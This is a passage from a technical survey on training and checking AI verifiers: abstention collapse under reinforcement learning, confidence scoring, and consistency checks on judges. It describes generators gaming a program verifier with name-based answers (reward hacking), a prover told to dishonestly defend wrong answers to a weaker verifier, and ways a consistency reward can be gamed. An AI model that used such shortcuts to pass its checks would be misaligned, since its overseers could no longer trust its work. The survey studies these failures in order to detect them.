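A verdict on an easy case earns 0.5 on average, while one on a hard case loses 1.5. If the model could adjust its behaviour on each case separately, training would produce the third behaviour. But a model uses the same weights for many cases, so the large losses on hard cases also push it towards abstaining on easy ones.

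A KL penalty doesn't stop this. Let a be the probability that the model gives a verdict on a case, v the log-odds of a, and v₀ their starting value. Training pushes v by

a · (1 − a) · [m − β · (v − v₀)]

where m is the average reward for a verdict on that case and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Both the reward and the penalty are multiplied by a(1 − a). This factor is about 0.11 when a is 88% and 0.01 when a is 1%. As the model approaches total abstention, the pull back towards its starting behaviour fades along with everything else.

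Average reward rises from −0.50 to 0 as the model collapses, so the reward curve alone doesn't reveal the problem. A developer also has to track the judged share. The proofs by Che and colleagues apply to a simplified model and don't fully cover an ordinary transformer, but the researchers report the same effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Within ten training steps, that model stopped answering questions it could still solve.

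### How GRPO can erase the penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of the chosen penalty. Suppose that seven of eight sampled responses abstain and the eighth gives a verdict. The verdict's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty L is 1 or 9. These balance when verdicts are right half the time, so the model learns a threshold of 50% whatever the penalty. Che and colleagues show that this happens once verdicts have become rare.

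*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) uses the same arithmetic to explain an earlier failure. Other researchers had tried to train a model to follow an accuracy target in its prompt, with a larger penalty for a higher target, but the target hardly affected the model's behaviour. Most groups contained only one or two distinct reward values, so dividing by the standard deviation removed almost all the information about the size of the penalty.

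He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. The penalty for a target t is t/(1 − t), which becomes very large as t approaches 1, so they also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets during training. With Qwen3-4B, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight sets of questions. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target. He and colleagues say that their reward describes ideal behaviour and doesn't guarantee a level of accuracy, so a developer who needs a guarantee would still have to calibrate a threshold.

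Pan and colleagues change the reward differently, raising the advantage of abstaining on questions where most sampled answers are wrong and lowering it where most are right. For Llama-3.1-8B, this produced better abstention than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets. That is close to what chance would give, and the comparison uses a single training run.

### A verdict that nobody can check

He, Pan and their colleagues trained models to answer questions. *Honesty Is a Race*, by Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), includes a task much closer to verification. A model reads a Python function and answers either BUGGY, with an input on which the function fails, or CORRECT. A program can confirm that the function fails on that input, but passing tests can't prove that a function is correct. The model therefore receives a reward of r for a failing input that works, and b for every CORRECT answer, even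 when the function is buggy.

If the model finds a working input for a buggy function with probability p, BUGGY earns pr on average and CORRECT earns b. Looking for the bug pays only if

p · r / b > 1

Before reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model had a p of 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, including two code models, logic problems and school mathematics. No run above the break-even point ended with the model giving the unchecked answer almost everywhere. Runs below it usually collapsed, although some recovered because training made the model better at the checkable answer and so raised p.

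Setting the reward for bugs too high caused the opposite error. When pr/b was 3, the two code models called correct functions correct only 45% and 52% of the time. When the ratio was 2, they did so about as often as before training. A developer therefore has to keep the ratio within a fairly narrow range, and the right reward changes as p changes.

A verifier can also earn the reward for abstaining without checking anything. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong verdict earns −L. Adding L to each reward and dividing by 1 + L changes these to 1, L/(1 + L) and 0. The break-even rule, with abstaining as the unchecked answer, then gives the same threshold as before. The school-mathematics setting used a reward of this kind. The model was right on 70% of the questions it answered, so answering earned a higher average reward as long as "I don't know" earned less than 0.7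 of the reward for a right answer.

The order of training can also prevent a collapse. On the harder logic problems, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with a generous reward for checkable answers, then cut the reward below the original break-even point. In all three runs, the model still gave the checkable answer on at least 67% of the problems that called for it. When training used the lower reward from the start, that figure fell to between 4% and 15%, and was at most 47% after 160 steps. On the easier logic problems, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations before reinforcement learning could still identify the right answers after a collapse, so the model seems to have kept the relevant knowledge but stopped using it in its verdicts.

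### Scoring confidence instead

Another approach is to require an answer every time, along with a stated confidence, and to score both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call this method RLCR. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

y − (c − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when c equals p, where it is p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and an accurate confidence.

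Damani and colleagues show that replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another standard measure, can give a model an incentive to answer wrongly. The table gives the highest expected reward under each score, calculated from the formulas.

| Chance that the answer is right | With the Brier score | With the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
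| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |

With the logarithmic score, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right gets more reward on average by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The Brier score avoids this only because a right answer earns a separate reward. Without that reward, an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would get the best possible score.

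Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents. ECE was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with a reward for correct answers alone, while accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other datasets, ECE averaged 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 with the correctness-only reward and 0.40 for the untrained model. The improvement carried over to new tasks, but an ECE of 0.21 is too high to set a threshold on the model's stated confidence without new calibration data.

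Che and colleagues recommend a similar reward to remedy collapse. The model always states a confidence during training, and the developer applies a threshold only when the model is in use. The model therefore can't drift into abstaining during training, and the developer can change the threshold without retraining.

This approach should suit verifiers. A verifier can give the probability that an output is sound, and it can't benefit from deliberate mistakes because it can't affect whether the output is right. The exception is a model that also writes the outputs, as Yang and colleagues' model did.

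A scored verifier can still learn very little from unbalanced data. If 5% of outputs are flawed, stating a 5% chance of a flaw every time loses only 0.0475 per case on the Brier score. Training on equal numbers of sound and flawed outputs gives the verifier more reason to tell them apart, but its stated probabilities will then be too high in use. A verifier calibrated on balanced data that reports a 90% chance of a flaw has odds of 9 to 1. If flaws occur in 5% of real outputs, those odds have to be divided by 19, which gives a probability of about 32%. (These calculations assume that only the proportion of flawed outputs changes.)

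### Confident blind spots

Abstention helps only with errors the verifier makes with low confidence. Suppose a verifier gives 80 wrong verdicts on 1,000 outputs. In 30 of these, it passes an output that uses the wrong units, with over 99% confidence. Its confidence is lower in the other 50. A stricter confidence threshold reduces the judged outputs to 400 and removes 45 of those 50 errors. The remaining 35 wrong verdicts are 8.75% of the judged outputs, up from 8% when the verifier judged everything.

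A calibration set with the usual proportion of unit errors would show that the threshold doesn't help, but one collected before the generator began making those errors would not. Even a valid guarantee applies only to the average error rate over all the cases the verifier judges. If unit errors made up 1% of those cases, the verifier could miss every one and still meet a 5% target.

Asking the verifier several times may not expose the problem either. Jung and colleagues' confidence measure depends on agreement between prompts, so a model that makes the same mistake under every prompt will still get a high confidence score. Jin and colleagues found with medical images that models often repeat their mistakes. The web search in Badshah and colleagues' system has a similar limit, because a confident verdict never triggers it.

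The random spot checks have to include judged cases, even the most confident ones. In the example, if people reviewed only the cases on which the verifier abstained, they would see none of the unit errors it had passed, so their labels could neither reveal the blind spot nor help to train it away. A random sample of 40 from the 400 judged cases would contain at least one unit error about 96% of the time. If a reviewer recognises it, the team can send every output that involves units to a stronger check, however confident the verdict, until it has retrained the verifier.

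## Detecting contradictions when the right answer is unknown

Spot checks depend on a reviewer who can tell whether a verdict is right. There may be no such person for a forecast about next year or a proof that no available mathematician can follow. A developer can still look for verdicts that contradict each other. At least one of them must be wrong, although the contradiction doesn't show which.

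### What a contradiction proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test for models that answer questions people can't. It adapts metamorphic testing, a method that software engineers use when they don't know a program's correct output. A model f is consistent with a rule if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

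Even when the correct outputs are unknown, a person can sometimes check how the inputs are related and work out what relation must hold between the correct outputs. For example, a team can't win a football tournament without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster should never give winning a higher probability than surviving the group stage. A single violation proves an error, but a model can pass any number of checks and still be wrong.

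Some contradictions also show how large the error must be. (The calculations in this part are not from a source.) Suppose a verifier gives a probability of 0.8 to "The numerator is 14" and 0.5 to "The numerator is not 14". If the first claim deserves a probability of p, the second deserves 1 − p, and the two errors satisfy

|0.8 − p| + |0.5 − (1 − p)| ≥ 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3

So the verifier is off by at least 0.15 on one of the claims, whatever p is. Subtracting 0.15 from both probabilities gives 0.65 and 0.35, which add up to 1. This lowers the sum of the two squared errors by 0.045 whether the numerator is 14 or not, but it doesn't show which claim is true.

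A second bound applies when the answers to a question exclude each other. If a verifier accepts k of them, at least k − 1 are false acceptances. Suppose a verifier checks several answers to each of 100 questions, and accepts one answer on 60 questions, two on 30 and three on 10. It has accepted 150 answers, of which at least 30 + 20 = 50 are wrong. The developer has to count 2/5 and 0.4 as the same answer, or the bound will be too high. The bound can also be far below the true number of false acceptances, since it is zero for a verifier that accepts exactly one wrong answer to every question.

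There are at least five places to look for contradictions. The examples use the fraction problem, where the numerator is 14 and the denominator is 35.

| What to compare | Example of a contradiction |
|---|---|
| A critique and its own verdict | The critique says step 3 is wrong, but the verdict says every step is right |
| A claim and its negation | The probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 above |
| The same content in different words | The verifier passes a solution that uses x and rejects the same solution with n |
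| Several pairwise rankings | Solution A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A |
| An output and its specification | The solution gives a denominator of 25, which is not 7 less than 3 × 14 |

When a verdict conflicts with its analysis, either one may be wrong. According to Hu and colleagues' tool for checking security explanations, even correct verdicts often did not follow from the analysis. A developer who discarded every verdict that conflicted with its analysis would therefore lose many correct ones.

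### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). A person can't say whether a rating of 0.3 is right, but can sometimes tell that two positions must have the same rating. For instance, if a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the expected result.

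| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changed by over 0.05 | Rating changed by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

The first row records the largest difference over seven rotations and reflections, so that test had more chances to reveal an error. A difference of 0.5 means that at least one rating is off by 0.25 or more. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that allowed checkmate. After that move, it gave Black no chance.

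When the engine searched eight times as many positions before giving a rating, failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that searched for boards with inconsistent ratings found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. A low rate of contradictions on ordinary inputs therefore doesn't show how a verifier will perform against a generator trained to exploit it.

The other two tests used language models that are now old. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo forecast sporting records for successive years, and some of the predicted records got worse over time, which a record can't do. In the bail test, GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant bail when the suspect had committed more crimes. A violation of the bail rule is slightly weaker evidence of an error, because that rule rests on a judgement about how courts should decide, while the rule about records follows from what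 a record is.

### Judges that contradict themselves

Language models that compare two answers often change their verdict when the answers swap places. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang et al., 2025) measured this on 1,120 pairs of answers. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave incompatible verdicts on 25.3% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama3-8B on 76.2%. At least one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong, so the models' overall error rates are at least half these figures, or about 13%, 22% and 38%.

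The team then built a test from 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version the answers came from six models of different strength, and in the hard version they all came from Gemini-2.5-Flash. Judges were inconsistent about three times as often on the hard version. Even GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best judges, contradicted themselves in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. The hard version is closer to what a verifier does in reinforcement learning, where it ranks several answers from the same generator.

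Feng and colleagues also look for contradictions across a whole ranking. A judge compares six answers in pairs, seeing each of the 15 pairs in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts. They then count the fewest verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. If there is a true ranking, at least that many verdicts are wrong. On complex tasks, human judges' verdicts needed 6.5 changes on average, or 22% of the total. Some of the questions may be matters of taste with no true ranking, and inconsistent verdicts on those need not be mistakes.

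The two measures ranked thirteen models in much the same order as two existing tests with answer keys, with rank correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9. A developer without labels could therefore use contradictions to choose between judges. But these were ordinary models, and the correlation might not hold for judges trained to be consistent.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reduced inconsistency without any training, and its results show how little accuracy may change when inconsistency falls. The usual method is to get a verdict with the two answers in each order and record a tie if the verdicts differ. TrustJudge instead adds up the judge's probabilities for a win, a loss and a tie over both orders and takes the most probable result. The table shows the share of five-answer groups whose rankings contained a contradiction, and the share of verdicts that matched human-checked ones.

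| Judge | Groups with a contradiction | Verdicts matching the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Contradictions fell by between 67% and 77%, but wrong verdicts fell by only 6% to 25%. One reason is that most contradictions involved ties. If A ties with B and B ties with C, the rule requires A to tie with C. But if a tie means "too close to call", two small differences can add up to a clear one, so all three verdicts can be reasonable. Removing ties eliminates these contradictions without making the judge better at telling good answers from bad.

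Wang and colleagues also compared a judge's scores for single answers with its choices between pairs of answers. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the two conflicted on 23.3% of pairs. Averaging the judge's probabilities over a 100-point scale reduced this to 14.9%. Not every conflict is an error, since two answers can both deserve 4 out of 5 while one is better than the other. A contradiction proves an error only if the consistency rule being tested has no such exceptions.

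### Renaming the objects in a task

Changing the names in a task can expose a generator that has gamed its verifier. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used puzzles about trains. The generator sees descriptions of several trains, is told which ones go east, and has to find a rule that explains their directions. If train0 has a red car and goes east while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good rule is "a train with a red car goes east". The verifier, a program rather than a learned model, applies the rule to the same trains and checks the results.

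The program would also accept "train0 goes east", which explains nothing. Helff and colleagues' isomorphic perturbation test rechecks the same answer after renaming the trains and cars. The rule about red cars still works, but the statement about train0 fails because no train has that name now. Here the contradiction does show which verdict was wrong, because a real rule can't depend on the names.

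On the 250 hardest puzzles, the original program would have accepted about 77% of GPT-5-nano's answers, but only 3% passed after renaming. GPT-5 took the shortcut on just 4 of 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5-mini took it on no puzzles at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Some answers just listed trains, while others put the list inside something that looked like a general rule.

Helff and colleagues found that the models they class as not trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, never took the shortcut. This classification is partly a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models. Three of the eight set-ups classed as trained with verifiable rewards also had no shortcuts. The team got better evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original program as the verifier and one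 with the version that renames the trains. With the original program, the rewards from the two checks began to diverge around step 250 and ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With renaming, they didn't diverge.

But the gap between the two checks can reveal only shortcuts that depend on names. A generator could describe each eastbound train by its full combination of colours and lengths and join the descriptions with "or". That list would pass both checks and leave the gap at zero. (This exploit is an inference, not something Helff and colleagues report.)

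A developer could apply the same test to a learned verifier by renaming the variables in a proof or the functions in a program and asking for a second verdict. The developer would also need several verdicts on the original wording, to see how much of any change comes from the new names rather than chance.

### Comparing a chip with its specification

Chip designers simulate a design before manufacturing it and compare its outputs with a reference model's predictions. The program that compares them, called a scoreboard, checks only what its developers thought to include. The scoreboard for one controller that produces timed pulses skips every pulse whose period differs from the prediction, so a bug that changes the period passes all the tests.

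Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Verify the Verifier*, look for such bugs in simulations that have already passed. Their system uses Claude Opus 5.5 for every step except the third:

1. The model reads the specification and a complete record of the signals in the simulation, and reports any behaviour that seems to contradict the specification. It doesn't see the design's code.
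2. It turns each contradiction into a precise condition that the design should always meet.
3. A formal verification tool tries to prove the condition, or finds a sequence of inputs that breaks it.
4. The model writes a test that reproduces the failure.

To evaluate the system, the team inserted 564 single-line bugs into four open-source designs, and 241 passed every existing test. After the team removed duplicates, changes with no effect and other unsuitable cases, 68 were left. A bug counted as found only if the tool showed that a condition failed on the altered design and proved that the same condition held on the original. The system found 41 of the 68 and reproduced 36 in simulation. When the model had only the specification and the names of the signals, it found 11.

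The false alarms show that a contradiction between the documentation and the code doesn't establish which is wrong. Of the 167 conditions that the model wrote, 86 also failed on the original design. Most of these correctly stated a documented requirement that the original design doesn't meet. For example, the documentation for one design says that switching off a channel resets it, but the code keeps the channel running until it has finished its pattern. When the model read records from the four unaltered designs, it reported nine contradictions, all of them real mismatches between the documentation and the code.

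In this experiment, the original design showed which side was wrong. A company working on a new chip has no bug-free original to compare against, so an engineer would have to read each failing condition and decide whether to correct the design, the documentation or the condition itself.

### Answers that survive questioning

A verifier can also try to draw out a contradiction by asking questions. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a procedure called Prover-Verifier Deliberation, in which the prover is a generator that has to defend its answer:

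1. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports the answer with three to five claims that can be checked separately.
2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim.
3. If challenged, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier responds again.
4. The exchange ends when the verifier accepts or rejects, or after 12 turns without a decision, which counts as a rejection.

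The system keeps an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. It abstains on the rest. Neither model was trained for the task or given the right answer. The table gives results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Prover and verifier | Judged share (answers kept) | Accuracy of kept answers | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, main results | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
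| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, appendix | 54.5% | 93.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |

The paper reports two quite different results for the first pair. A follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, who formalized this kind of questioning as an interactive proof, uses the second. In both results, the kept answers were much more accurate than the rest. With Gemini, the verifier added little because most of the discarded answers were also right.

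Asking Sonnet eight times and keeping an answer only when all eight responses agreed did about as well as deliberation. It kept 72% of answers, with 91.5% accuracy. Deliberation's clearest advantage is that it needed only about three model calls per question. The two methods also make somewhat different mistakes. Answers that passed both the eight-sample test and a stricter form of deliberation, in which the verifier was told to challenge by default, were right 96.3% of the time and made up 54% of the total.

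The method fails when the verifier lacks the knowledge to generate good questions. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25.0% of its right ones. Of the kept answers, 15.2% were correct. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, the system kept 36.9% of wrong first answers and 73.5% of right ones. A developer could detect the failure with Haiku only by comparing the accuracy of kept and discarded answers, which, according to the follow-up, requires knowing which answers are right. Sedoc and colleagues nevertheless describe the failure as a warning sign that requires no answer key.

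Zhang and colleagues also tested a dishonest prover. They gave Sonnet the right answer to each GPQA question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Haiku accepted a larger share of honest mistakes, 7 of 47 (14.9%). This is probably because Sonnet makes honest mistakes on hard questions, where the wrong answer is plausible, whereas the dishonest prover also had to defend wrong answers to easy ones. The test covers two sets of instructions to one model. A prover trained to convince Haiku might do much better.

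### Errors that leave no contradiction

If a model makes the same mistake every time, comparing its answers won't reveal it. In one baseline, Sedoc and colleagues had Sonnet criticise its answer and try again, and trusted answers that stayed the same. This method trusted 93% of answers, of which 82.6% were right, compared with 78.6% of the answers it didn't trust. These figures imply that 32 of the 35 wrong answers passed. A stricter test required eight samples to agree, but 12 of 33 wrong answers still passed, and 4 of those 12 also passed the stricter form of deliberation.

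Omissions can also go undetected, because a missing statement can't conflict with anything else in the output. A specification helps only if it covers what is missing and the checking model detects the absence. In the chip study, the model failed to report 13 of the 68 planted bugs. In all 13 cases its report focused on a mismatch that was also in the original design, but several of the bugs removed a behaviour instead of changing it. One prevented an alert from ever being raised, and Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues point out that a missing alert is harder to see in a record of signals than a wrong value.

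A verifier can also be consistent because its output doesn't depend on its input. The table shows which simple verifiers each check would catch on the fraction problem. The second check uses three different numerators, and the probabilities the verifier assigns to them should add up to no more than 1.

| Verifier's behaviour | Claim and negation | Three different answers | Reworded solution |
|---|---|---|---|
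| Gives everything 1 | Exposed (total 2) | Exposed (total 3) | Passes |
| Gives everything 0 | Exposed (total 0) | Passes (total 0) | Passes |
| Gives everything 0.5 | Passes (total 1) | Exposed (total 1.5) | Passes |
| Is certain that the numerator is 7 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Rewording doesn't expose constant verifiers, so a developer who used only that check could mistake a useless verifier for a perfect one. The first two checks together expose every constant verifier, but not one that is confidently wrong. Consistency checks on rankings have the same weakness. A judge that declares every pair a tie, or one that always prefers the longer answer, would get a perfect score on both of Feng and colleagues' measures.

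When Sedoc and colleagues had Sonnet play both prover and verifier in a single response, it accepted its own answer every time unless the instructions required at least one challenge.

### Rewarding consistency

These gaps matter more if a developer trains a verifier to avoid contradictions. Suppose the verifier gives a probability of a to a claim and b to its negation, and earns

1 − |a + b − 1|

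The pair 0.8 and 0.5 earns 0.7. The pair 0.5 and 0.5 earns the full reward of 1, as does any other pair that adds up to 1, even one that expresses total confidence in a false claim. The verifier can therefore earn the full reward by subtracting its first score from 1 to get the second, without learning which claims are true.

The TrustJudge results are a mild example of consistency improving much faster than accuracy, even though nobody had trained the judges to be consistent. The always-yes collapse in Dash and colleagues' experiment is more extreme. Their reward was for approval, not consistency, but a model that approves everything also agrees with itself on every vote, so comparing its votes would not have revealed the problem.

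Helff and colleagues' reward avoided this because it was never given for consistency alone. An answer also had to sort the renamed trains correctly, which a constant answer can't do. They could check the sorting because their puzzles come with the right labels. If a developer has labels for both a claim and its negation, a consistency reward is unnecessary, since two correct verdicts can't contradict each other. It can help only on unlabelled cases, where gaming is also hardest to detect.

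Using contradictions to choose which cases an expert labels is safer than including them in the reward. Every real contradiction contains at least one error, whereas a random sample of outputs that the verifier passed would usually contain few. But contradictions don't reveal errors that the verifier makes consistently, so the team would still need random spot checks. Even those checks would miss consistent errors that no reviewer can recognise.
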